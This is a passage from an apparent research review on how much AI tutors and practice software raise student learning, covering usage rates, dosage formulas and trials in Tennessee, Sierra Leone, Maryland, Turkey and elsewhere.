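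The trial didn't test the new version, which Khan Academy scheduled for all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee sessions had ended. It did include a weaker test of the same idea. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy set the chat window to open automatically soon after an exercise page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages, even after mistakes. The redesign could still work, because an open window is easier to ignore than an offer of help with a specific error. In a short companion experiment in the same district, reported by Chalkbeat, students whose tutor popped up unprompted worked more slowly but more accurately.

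### When students skip the sessions

The Tennessee students had five compulsory sessions a week of 25 to 40 minutes each, a total of two to three and a half hours. But in the second year, students still attending the sessions practised for only about 45 minutes a week. Tests, assemblies, field trips and staff absences took up much of the remaining time.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor that show how much lower use can fall. The trials included 174 children in an after-school program and 181 during school hours, all in grades one to five. Schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week for 14 to 31 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned some children to use the tutor alone and others to use it in a small group with someone who encouraged them. That person was an after-school staff member in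 one district and a middle school student in the other.

Among children working alone, 39 percent in the after-school program and 47 percent in the other district, where children used the tutor in class, never used it. Average use was 2.2 minutes a week after school and 5.2 minutes in class. In weeks when children logged in, they used the tutor for about 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in class, but on average they logged in during only four or five weeks of the trial.

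The human encouragers raised use by about one minute a week after school and by 4.4 minutes in class, even though they spent part of each session talking with the children instead of letting them read. The after-school increase is only weakly significant. Children with an encourager also read 71 to 80 percent more stories, but from a very low base. They were no more likely to log in at least once, and their reading scores did not improve.

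Both groups had the AI tutor, so these trials tested the encouragers, not whether the tutor teaches reading. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." The researchers also don't know why the children used the tutor so little. Some may have found it dull, and some teachers may have had better plans for the time. For a forecaster, scheduled sessions are weak evidence of use unless somebody makes sure they take place.

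### From minutes to an effect

A forecaster can turn an estimate of use into an estimate of learning with two short formulas:

hours = average minutes per week × weeks / 60

effect = hours × return per hour

Estimating the return per hour requires a trial that measured both use and learning. In the second year in Tennessee, assigned students averaged 10.8 hours of practice and gained 0.084 SD, a return of 0.0078 SD per hour (0.084/10.8). Using both years, Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.0072, with a standard error of 0.0040, so the true return could be close to zero or twice as high. Eames and colleagues' estimate of 0.0047 is lower but much more precise.

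Children who use a tutor for 2 to 5 minutes a week accumulate one to two and a half hours over 30 weeks. At the Tennessee return, that would raise scores by 0.007 to 0.018 SD. A reading tutor may not have the same return as mathematics practice, but even at five times the Tennessee figure, two and a half hours would raise scores by only 0.09 SD. The estimated effect of the encouragers on reading scores had a standard error of 0.09 in the larger treatment group and 0.14 in the smaller, so even in the larger group an effect would have had to reach about 0.17 SD to be statistically significant.

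The formulas can also be used to calculate how much practice a promised gain requires. At 0.0072 SD per hour, a gain of 0.10 SD takes about 14 hours, or 28 minutes a week for 30 weeks. Matching a good human tutor's gain of a third of an SD would take about 46 hours, or more than 90 minutes a week. That is beyond the range Eames and colleagues observed, and the gain per hour might well fall as students run out of suitable exercises or miss other lessons. A tutor that makes each hour more productive would be a better way to achieve a large gain.

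The average minutes should include students who never log in. In the after-school reading trial, children averaged 13 minutes a week in the weeks when they used the tutor. Over 30 weeks, that would be 6.6 hours, but the true average was about one hour. The number of weeks should also account for the time schools lose at the start of term and during tests. Tennessee's second-year schedule guaranteed only 20 weeks of sessions, although students also practised outside them.

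The gain per hour of practice depends on what the practice replaces, which in Tennessee was other remedial mathematics. It also varies by program and age. In the federal software study, it was about 0.005 SD for sixth-grade mathematics, close to Eames and colleagues' figure, but almost zero for first-grade reading.

A forecaster should not multiply the earlier starting estimates by expected take-up, because they already average over all students assigned to a program, including those who barely used it. At the gain per hour estimated in Tennessee, the starting estimate of 0.05 SD for school mathematics with ordinary support corresponds to about 7 hours of practice a year, and the 0.12 SD estimate for well-supported mathematics to about 17 hours. A district that expects its students to practise much more or less than that should adjust the estimate in proportion.

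### What raises use

Of the ways to increase use, supervision has the strongest evidence. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Every school had access to Khan Academy, but randomly chosen schools also got a supervisor whose only job was to support its use. The supervisors kept the internet connection running, protected the weekly practice time, watched students in class and matched exercises to lessons. Average use rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Over 31 weeks, mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation (0.45, according to Khan).

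The extra 40 minutes a week amount to about 21 hours, so the gain was roughly 0.021 SD per hour, three times the Tennessee figure. The extra time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The supervisors also improved how students spent the time, and the alternative to supervised practice may have been less effective than Tennessee's remedial sessions. An American district should not assume the same gain per hour, but the increase in use is relevant anywhere, since all the schools had the same software.

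Coaching teachers is a less expensive form of support. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a program that coached teachers in using Khan Academy. The program aimed for at least an hour of practice a week, according to Results for America's *Khoaching with Khan Academy (KWiK)*. It raised mathematics scores by 0.12 to 0.22 SD, with the gains concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes a week. A summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation reports that seventh and eighth graders did not benefit. Students who practised for at least 50 minutes a week were more likely to gain, but the large majority in those two grades practised less than that.

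These results don't necessarily contradict Eames and colleagues, who found no minimum, because nobody assigned classes at random to practise for 35 minutes. The teachers whose classes reached 35 minutes believed in the program from the start, had a clear plan for when students would practise, and followed up with those who struggled. Their classes might have learned more than others even with the same amount of practice. A forecaster can treat 35 minutes as a sign that a class is running the program well, without assuming that 30 minutes would be wasted.

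Use also seems to rise when teachers assign specific problems. During 2025–26, 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that helps with problems their teachers assign. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half of them solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year. Students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher and draw on a shared whiteboard. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks talking to the tutor made students want to use it. The teachers' assignments could explain the use equally well, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

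Only 6 percent of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, so by this stricter measure it had the 5 percent problem too. A company can report high or low use of the same product depending on the threshold it chooses, so a buyer should ask for the average minutes of use.

Students who solved two or more problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who solved fewer or none. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) explains that the nonprofit funding the study commissioned comparisons between users and similar non-users, not randomized trials. By the dosage formula, a student who solved 50 problems at ten minutes each would have spent about eight hours on them, so a gain of 0.11 SD would be 0.013 SD per hour, nearly twice the Tennessee figure. Goblins may be unusually effective, but part of the difference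 is probably because more motivated students solved more problems.

There is less evidence about tutors that start the conversation. With these tutors, students don't need to ask for help, which most of the Tennessee students avoided doing. But students can close a message as easily as ignore a button, and the automatic chat window in Tennessee had no visible effect. Until a trial of Khan Academy's redesign shows how often students reply after a mistake, a forecaster should assume only a modest increase over the 17 percent recorded with the old version.

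The table gives rough planning figures for mathematics practice software with an AI tutor. The usage ranges are judgments based on the reading trials, the ordinary classrooms that Eames and colleagues studied, and the supervised programs in Tennessee and India.

| How the school runs the program | Average use per student offered it | Hours over 30 weeks | Gain at 0.0072 SD per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
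| Accounts only, or sessions that nobody enforces | 0 to 5 minutes a week | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.02 SD |
| Ordinary classroom use, as each teacher chooses | 10 to 15 minutes a week | 5 to 7.5 | 0.04 to 0.05 SD |
| Regular compulsory sessions with active supervision | 20 to 45 minutes a week | 10 to 22.5 | 0.07 to 0.16 SD |

A district can find out which row it is in after six weeks, without waiting for test scores, by dividing the total minutes on the program by the number of students offered it and then by six. If it planned for 30 minutes a week and students are averaging 4, it should cut its forecast to almost nothing or find out why the sessions are not taking place.

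## Checking against trials of AI tutors

The starting estimates come mostly from studies of software built before language models. Trials of AI tutors can now test those estimates, but as with practice software, what a trial can show depends on what its comparison students did. Researchers have compared AI tutors with ordinary lessons, no extra teaching, studying alone and human tutors.

### How much evidence there is

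Stanford University's AI Hub for Education had collected 1,686 papers on AI in schools by the end of June 2026. In a review that November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted only 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in a review eight months earlier. Forty-two of the 52 examined tools for students, mostly in higher education. Five of the newly added student studies took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none.

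Most of the studies are short, and many are small. The follow-up tests that found continuing gains came only three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether gains last. At least 13 of the 42 student studies had fewer than 100 participants.

The count of 52 is incomplete. The review draws mainly on preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening. Its tables leave out three well-known trials, in Ghana, in Nigeria and at Harvard. The review also stops at June 2026, before the results from Tennessee and Maryland came out.

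### In place of ordinary lessons

Google's Gemini chatbot has a mode called Guided Learning, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them solutions. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a trial of it with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons.

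Students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. Teachers set each lesson's goals, wrote the first prompts for students to type, and led a class discussion at the end. Google had asked for 12 hours of use, and the classes averaged about 15. A testing company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics test. Half its questions covered topics from those weeks, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier grades.

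Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488, p = 0.029). The estimate adjusts for starting scores, because the Gemini classes began slightly behind. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The whole gain came from the eighth-grade classes, which is another reason to treat the average with caution.

Dropout is a smaller concern. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists dropout as unrelated to treatment, although Google found that students in Gemini classes were about three percentage points more likely to take the final test. That difference is too small to produce a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation.

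The ordinary lessons were a weak alternative. Students in the comparison classes barely improved between the two tests (0.007 SD). Google and Fab AI equate the gain from Gemini with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, but that figure is high largely because students there usually progress slowly. A school where ordinary lessons work well would lose more by replacing half of them.

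Extra teaching time cannot explain the result, since Gemini replaced existing lessons. Teacher training cannot explain it either, because teachers in both groups attended the same one-day course before the researchers assigned their classes. But the Gemini classes also got devices, a set lesson structure and regular work in pairs. Each school had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. To isolate the chatbot's effect, a trial would have to give the comparison classes the same structured pair work with a textbook or practice software.

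A physics course at Harvard offered a much stronger alternative to the AI tutor. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a crossover trial with 194 students. In the first week, half of them studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half covered it in class, working through problems in groups with help from instructors. The next week the groups swapped methods for a new topic. Students were tested on each topic straight after the lesson.

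Students' median learning gains were more than twice as large with the AI tutor as in the 60-minute class, and they typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor. Kestin and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.73 to 1.3 SD, depending on the method of calculation. This is the most impressive result for an AI tutor against good teaching, and the crossover design makes it hard to attribute to abler students. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) explains that the developers prepared the tutor carefully, putting step-by-step solutions into its instructions so that its explanations would be accurate.

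However, the trial covered only two lessons, and its tests covered exactly what each had taught. Students who learn a lesson on fluids faster will not necessarily do better on a final exam four months later, when they have had time to revise and forget. For many, working with a chatbot may also have been a novelty that would wear off over a term. The trial is good evidence that a well-prepared AI tutor can introduce a topic before class, but it doesn't show what would happen to grades if the tutor replaced classes all year.

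Two American studies used state exams to test Coursemojo, an AI tutor that asks sixth graders questions about their reading and gives feedback on their writing during English lessons. According to Walker and colleagues, users scored about 8 points higher than comparison students on Tennessee's exam in a study of 2,045 students, and 10.5 points higher on the Texas exam in a study of 2,771. In the Texas study, the two groups did not differ significantly on MAP, the test used in the Khan Academy trial. Both studies were quasi-experiments, but they are still a reason to think the low starting estimate for reading, 0.03 SD, could be too cautious for a tutor that is part of the lesson.

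### On top of ordinary lessons

The trials in Ghana and Nigeria added an AI tutor to the normal school week. In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. It offers short lessons with practice questions and hints. The trial included about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. One group used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week over eight months, in addition to their ordinary mathematics lessons, while the other group had only the lessons. The Rori group finished 0.37 SD ahead.

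They had also spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Another weakness is that there were only 11 schools. The researchers assigned whole schools to one group or the other, so a new principal or a strong mathematics department in one or two of them could noticeably shift the result, however many students each school had.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) describes the World Bank's after-school program in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided them in two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks, or 18 hours in all. Comparison students did not attend.

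This trial's best-known result, a gain of 0.31 SD, comes from a test that covered artificial intelligence and digital skills as well as English. Six weeks of using a chatbot in a computer room should improve anyone's scores on the questions about AI and digital skills. In English, the subject the program was meant to teach, the gain was 0.23 SD. Participants also did better on their schools' regular end-of-year exam, which covered far more than the program had, so it is less likely that they had merely practised for a narrow test.

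As in Ghana, the comparison group got no extra teaching. The teachers also monitored and guided students, a role that De Simone and colleagues, quoted by Burns, call "essential". Human tutoring programs with 100 to 399 students average 0.32 SD over 39 hours, so 0.23 SD from 18 extra hours with a teacher and a chatbot is good but not extraordinary. A ministry can use the result as it stands if it wants to run the same after-school program, but not if it plans to give students Copilot accounts.

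### Compared with studying alone

Many students will use an AI tutor to revise, so it is useful to compare the tutor with whatever they would otherwise use. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in English secondary schools. It tested Medly, an AI tutor that sets science questions in the style of GCSEs, the national exams students take at 16, and marks the written answers. The students, in Years 9 and 10, had already been taught the topic in class. Half, chosen at random, had one Medly activity of about 30 minutes a week for four weeks. The rest had 30 minutes a week to revise the same topic with anything except Medly.

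After adjusting for their first test, Medly students scored 13.95 out of 35 on the final test and comparison students scored 11.39. The difference is 0.33 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.48. Since some comparison students revised with established practice websites, the trial suggests that Medly is better than at least some existing software.

However, only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second. The comparison group lost 33.2 percent of its students, and the Medly group lost 27.7 percent. The true effect is smaller than 0.33 SD if the comparison students who left were stronger than those who stayed, and larger if they were weaker. It is also unclear how much revision either group did, because teachers in only six of the 39 class trials returned the survey about it. An AI system marked the tests, and teachers then checked the marks and could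 change them. These teachers could have known which students had used Medly.

The test also covered only one topic per student, such as electrolysis. Four activities take about two hours, so a gain of 0.33 SD is more than 0.16 SD per hour, over 20 times the hourly gain from mathematics practice in Tennessee. The narrow test probably explains most of that difference.

Two laboratory-style studies of university students also controlled the time spent. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students in Germany studied a textbook chapter, some with an AI tutor and others without. Those with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on a test where correct answers earned money. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates in the United States studied an unfamiliar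 topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those who'd had the chatbot scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later.

These two results agree well, and they help separate the effect of the AI from the effects of extra time and a teacher's support. They come from a single sitting in which students had nothing to do but study, so a forecaster can use them to judge what an AI tutor adds while a student is working with it, but not how often students will choose to use it.

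The table compares the five trials that took place in schools or as part of a university course.

| Trial | What comparison students did | Time with the AI tutor | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons for the same total time | About 15 hours | Written by a testing company, half on recent topics | 0.26 SD |
| Harvard physics | An active class on the same topic | About 50 minutes per student | On that lesson, straight afterwards | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
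| Rori, Ghana | Ordinary lessons, with an hour less mathematics a week | 1 hour a week for eight months | Mathematics | 0.37 SD |
| Copilot, Nigeria | No after-school sessions | 18 hours | English questions on the program's test | 0.23 SD |
| Medly, England | Revision with other resources | About 2 hours | On one topic already taught | 0.33 SD |

The African trials are consistent with the starting estimate of 0.20 SD for schools where ordinary teaching is weak. The Sierra Leone result has a standard error of 0.115, so with the same spread of 0.10 as before, the shrinkage formula gives that trial a weight of 0.43 and raises the estimate only to 0.22 SD. The other two trials do not justify a much higher estimate, because both added teaching time. They also do not show that AI tutors work better than older software in such schools, since supervised practice on Khan Academy in India raised mathematics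 scores by 0.45 SD.

The Medly trial is encouraging for schools with ordinary teaching, but it is too narrow to change the estimate much. The evidence from Tennessee is broader. Khan Academy with its AI tutor raised scores there by about 0.06 SD a year, which is within the range expected of practice software alone.

### Working with human tutors

One trial has compared an AI tutor directly with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British company Eedi, tested LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching. On Eedi's mathematics platform, each wrong answer points to a particular misunderstanding. The platform offers help when a student gets the first question in a unit wrong.

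The trial lasted seven weeks and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to prewritten hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Each time a student in the chat group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

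| Result after help | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better measure of learning because students answered that question without help and it was on a new topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better. These results are good evidence that LearnLM was not much worse than the human tutors, but weaker evidence that it was better.

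The two rows also show that results can depend heavily on when researchers test students. Human tutors beat hints by 26 points on the question the student had just discussed, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. A company that reported only how often students corrected their mistakes would make any kind of tutoring look far more valuable than it is.

Supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages without changes and found only five factual errors. Most of their edits were not about mathematics. They most often stepped in to change the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student understood the problem and wanted to move on. Without a supervisor, some of those students might have stopped replying. The trial therefore measured how well human tutors teach with a good AI assistant and did not test an AI tutor on its own.

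The trial also could not measure effects that build up over months, because the same students switched between the two kinds of tutoring and any such effect would have carried over into both. Several tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, which may have improved the sessions they taught alone and reduced the difference between the two.

A second trial avoids some of these problems. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study of 1,525 students in ten schools. The study uses an outside standardized test, STAR Maths, and results are due in summer 2026. One group gets practice questions and videos, a second gets human tutors, a third gets an AI tutor with information about the individual student, and a fourth gets the AI tutor without that information. Humans again review every message the AI tutor drafts, so even a clear success would not show whether a school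 could do without the supervisors, whose wages make up much of the cost of tutoring.

Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, suggests to human tutors what they might say next in an online session, and does not talk to students itself. Wang and colleagues tested it in a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 students in American schools with many low-income families. The comparison students' tutors did not get the suggestions. Over two months, students whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot were about 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The benefit was larger for students of less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

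That gain is modest, and it was measured with a short check at the end of each session, not a later exam. But it came on top of tutoring that students were already attending, so it did not depend on students choosing to use a chatbot. Because the assistant helps weaker tutors most, a district that already pays for human tutoring could expect it to recover a small part of the quality lost when the program expands.

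### The Maryland trial

In the largest randomized trial of an AI tutor across a university's courses, grades fell. The University of Maryland built the tutor, a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It sits inside the website where students find their coursework, and it answers questions using materials the instructor has chosen. Barshay reports that the university planned to offer it to all 40,000 students, but the provost first asked Jing Liu, who also led the Goblins study, to test it.

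*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes a fall 2025 trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower where students had access to the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.10).

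Students with access also did less on the course website. In sections of the same course, they viewed fewer pages (by 0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (by 0.51 SD). Their recorded participation, which includes quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, was 0.90 SD lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced activities that help students learn. Students who used the assistant mostly wanted quick answers. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on a student's own work.

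In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues that students used the assistant so little that it should have had no visible effect, and that the large losses are therefore not believable. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. Most of the use was in one or two science and technology courses. The assistant had a tutor mode that guided students toward an answer, but by default it gave them the answer, and only two instructors ended the term with tutor mode on.

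The take-up formula supports this objection. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD. Comparing sections of the same course gives a drop of about 2.5 SD, if take-up there was the same. These drops would be about as large as the two-sigma gain Bloom reported for one-to-one tutoring, even though many of these students opened the program only once.

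So if the loss is real, it must have affected students who never used the assistant. The University of Maryland's summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, states that the findings held for students who had access to the assistant but did not use it. Liu and colleagues' explanation, in a passage Bartanen quotes, begins with "the broader AI environment in the university and society". Students could already use ChatGPT and similar programs. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), summarizes the idea that an official chatbot on the course page made using AI seem expected or allowed. Students may then have relied more on other chatbots and done less of the work themselves.

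This could have happened, but other findings from the trial fit it poorly. If students had handed more of their homework to chatbots, their homework scores should have risen even as their exam results fell, but homework scores stayed the same or fell. Students in the comparison group could use the same outside chatbots, so one extra link on a course page would have had to change students' habits a great deal.

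Differences between instructors are at least as likely an explanation. Instructors set the final grades and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, so a strict grader, or one who gives quizzes on paper, lowers the figures for a whole class. With only 15 instructors in each group, random assignment may not have balanced these habits, and the comparison among sections of the same course relies on even fewer instructors. Instructors might also have changed how they taught once their course had an assistant, for example by posting fewer activities. That would be a real effect of the program, but not of the AI's conversations with students.

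A loss of 0.29 SD that falls just short of significance implies a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.02. If a forecaster starts by expecting access alone to have no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around that estimate, the shrinkage formula gives this trial a weight of roughly 0.28, which moves the forecast to about −0.08 SD.

Other term-long studies suggest an effect closer to zero. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant difference in performance between students in a marketing course who had a tutor built on the course materials and those who did not. Walker and colleagues list a study of 155 students in a mathematics course, where an AI tutor improved homework but had no significant effect on unaided exams. They also list a study of 28,833 students in an online economics course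 in Turkey, where personal messages written by a language model slightly raised midterm scores but not final exam scores.

None of these term-long studies reproduces the gains of 0.23 to 0.27 SD from the single-sitting experiments. This suggests that AI tutors can help university students while they study, but that this help seldom improves their final results when students decide whether and how to use the tutors. Almost nobody in the Maryland trial used a tutor that guides students through assigned problems, so the trial is not evidence against that kind of tutor.

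Maryland has put its wider launch on hold. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, said that the study had produced no clear findings and that the university needed to learn what support such tools require (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). If a university adds a chatbot to its course pages but assigns no work in it, the best forecast is that the chatbot will have almost no effect on grades, with a small loss more likely than a small gain.

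## Separating what the AI adds: the same practice with and without it

The trial in Sierra Leone could not isolate the chatbot's effect. To do that, researchers have to give two groups the same practice and add the AI for only one. They also have to test students without the AI, because work done with it doesn't measure what the students have learned.

### Performance with help and learning without it

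Suppose a student solves eight out of ten equations with a chatbot's help, and three out of ten alone a week later. The first score measures performance, meaning what the student and the chatbot can do together. To estimate learning, researchers compare the second score with that of similar students who practised without the chatbot. If those students also solve three, the chatbot added nothing. If they solve five, the chatbot did harm, even though the student scored well during practice.

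The timing of the test matters too. A few minutes after practice, students can often repeat a method they have just seen without understanding it. A test a week later measures only what they remember, which is closer to what a final exam or the next unit requires. But forgetting shrinks any difference between the groups, so a short delayed test can easily miss a small gain.

Students' scores without AI matter because most school exams are still unaided, later topics build on earlier ones, and people who never learned a skill will have trouble noticing when an AI gets it wrong. Some people will object that these scores hardly matter if students will always have AI from now on, and for some tasks that may be right.

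Practice software had this problem long before language models. In Cognitive Tutor, students could keep clicking for help until the exact step appeared and then copy it, or try one number after another until the program accepted one. The learning scientist Ryan Baker called this "gaming the system". Students had to game prewritten hints one step at a time, but an ordinary chatbot will supply the whole solution in reply to a single message.

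### An open chatbot and a restricted tutor in Turkey

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

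Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had their books and notes, and others also had an open chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third set had a restricted tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. Its instructions were to give hints but never the full solution, and teachers had supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

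The table gives the average score in each group, found by adding the estimated effect of each program to the average without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Restricted tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students with the open chatbot scored about 50 percent higher in practice than students with only books, but 17 percent lower (about 0.2 SD) on the exam. The restricted tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores.

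Bastani and colleagues looked for the cause of the harm in their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The students' most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it that message themselves, its answer was right only 51 percent of the time. If students had been studying its explanations, faulty reasoning on a practice problem should have misled them on the matching exam problem, but it did not measurably do so. Students should also have caught arithmetic errors more easily than errors in method, but both lowered practice scores by similar amounts. The most likely explanation is that many students copied the answers without working through them.

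Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, but greater accuracy would not fix a problem caused by copying and could make it worse, since students have less reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right.

Students with the open chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the restricted tutor mistakenly thought it had improved their exam performance.

Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial cannot show whether the loss would have lasted. Although exam scores were nearly identical with the restricted tutor, the trial does not rule out a gain from it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, which includes gains as large as those practice software usually produces in schools.

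### The NUMI experiment

The comparison students in Turkey had no computers, so that trial could not show what AI adds to practice software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) compared practice software with and without AI in Hamilton County, Tennessee, using NUMI, a program they built for the purpose. In one week of March 2026, 6,997 students in grades six to eight logged in to NUMI during an ordinary mathematics class. About 90 percent took a short test the following week.

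All students got a video, practice questions, immediate marking and worked solutions after wrong answers. A random half also got an AI tutor. Before trying a question, these students could ask for help getting started, and NUMI offered a choice between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one. After a first mistake, the tutor took them through the solution step by step without being asked. They could also type questions to it.

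The researchers thought students might ignore this help unless they had a reason to want it. They therefore assigned half the students to a stricter rule, again at random and independently of who had the AI. These students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while the others could move on much more freely. The table compares the four resulting groups on the first of two exercises and on the test a week later. The figures are sums of the estimated effects of the AI, the rule and the two combined.

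| Version of NUMI | Questions completed | Minutes on the exercise | Reached three in a row | Practised topic, correct a week later | Other topic, correct a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no rule | 5.2 | 9.0 | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, no rule | 4.2 | 10.6 | 28% | 37% | 32% |
| Rule, no AI | 9.8 | 15.7 | 58% | 37% | 32% |
| AI and rule | 6.9 | 16.9 | 57% | 39% | 33% |

The rule nearly doubled both the number of questions students completed and the share who got three correct answers in a row, yet students did no better a week later. Some may have reached three by luck or by getting used to one type of question, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it. With the values in the earlier example, three correct answers in a row are also enough for Cognitive Tutor's model to count a skill as mastered, so a dashboard that shows many mastered skills is not proof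 that students have learned them.

The AI made students slower and more accurate. Among students under the rule, those with the AI completed about three fewer questions in slightly more time. After a mistake, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, and they needed about one fewer attempt but nearly three more minutes to reach a correct answer. These figures for what happened after a mistake are less reliable than the rest, because the AI also changed which students made mistakes and when. Some of the early improvement probably came from the help students got before answering, but the walkthroughs seem to have contributed too. Even after a conservative adjustment for the earlier help, students with the AI were 5.9 points more likely to follow a wrong second answer with a correct third one.

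The most favorable result for learning comes from the test question that matched the first exercise. Among students under the rule, 40.2 percent of those with the AI answered it correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it (p = 0.065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group was simply better at mathematics.

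Oreopoulos and colleagues emphasize the first exercise because nearly everyone reached it, whereas the AI and the rule both affected how many students got to the second. This makes sense for understanding how the tutor works, but a school has a fixed class period, so it should also count the questions students never reach against the tutor. Across both exercises, adding the AI when the rule was in place raised the advantage of practised over unpractised material by only about 1.3 percentage points per question, which could easily be due to chance. Students with both the AI and the rule did no better on the practised topic than students with neither.

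Even so, a small gain would be worth having. One class period of practice without the AI raised scores on the practised topic by about 5 points per question, so another 1.3 points from the AI would increase the benefit of practice by about a quarter. If the same proportion held over a year, the starting estimate of 0.05 SD for school mathematics with ordinary support would rise to about 0.06. The data are also compatible with the AI adding nothing or nearly doubling the gain from practice.

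Several things could have hidden a larger effect. The test had only four questions. The website was slow on the first days, which hurt the AI group more because it exchanged more messages with the server. The AI helped students recover from mistakes more on the days when the site was faster. A single session also can't show what happens once students get used to a tutor or tire of it.

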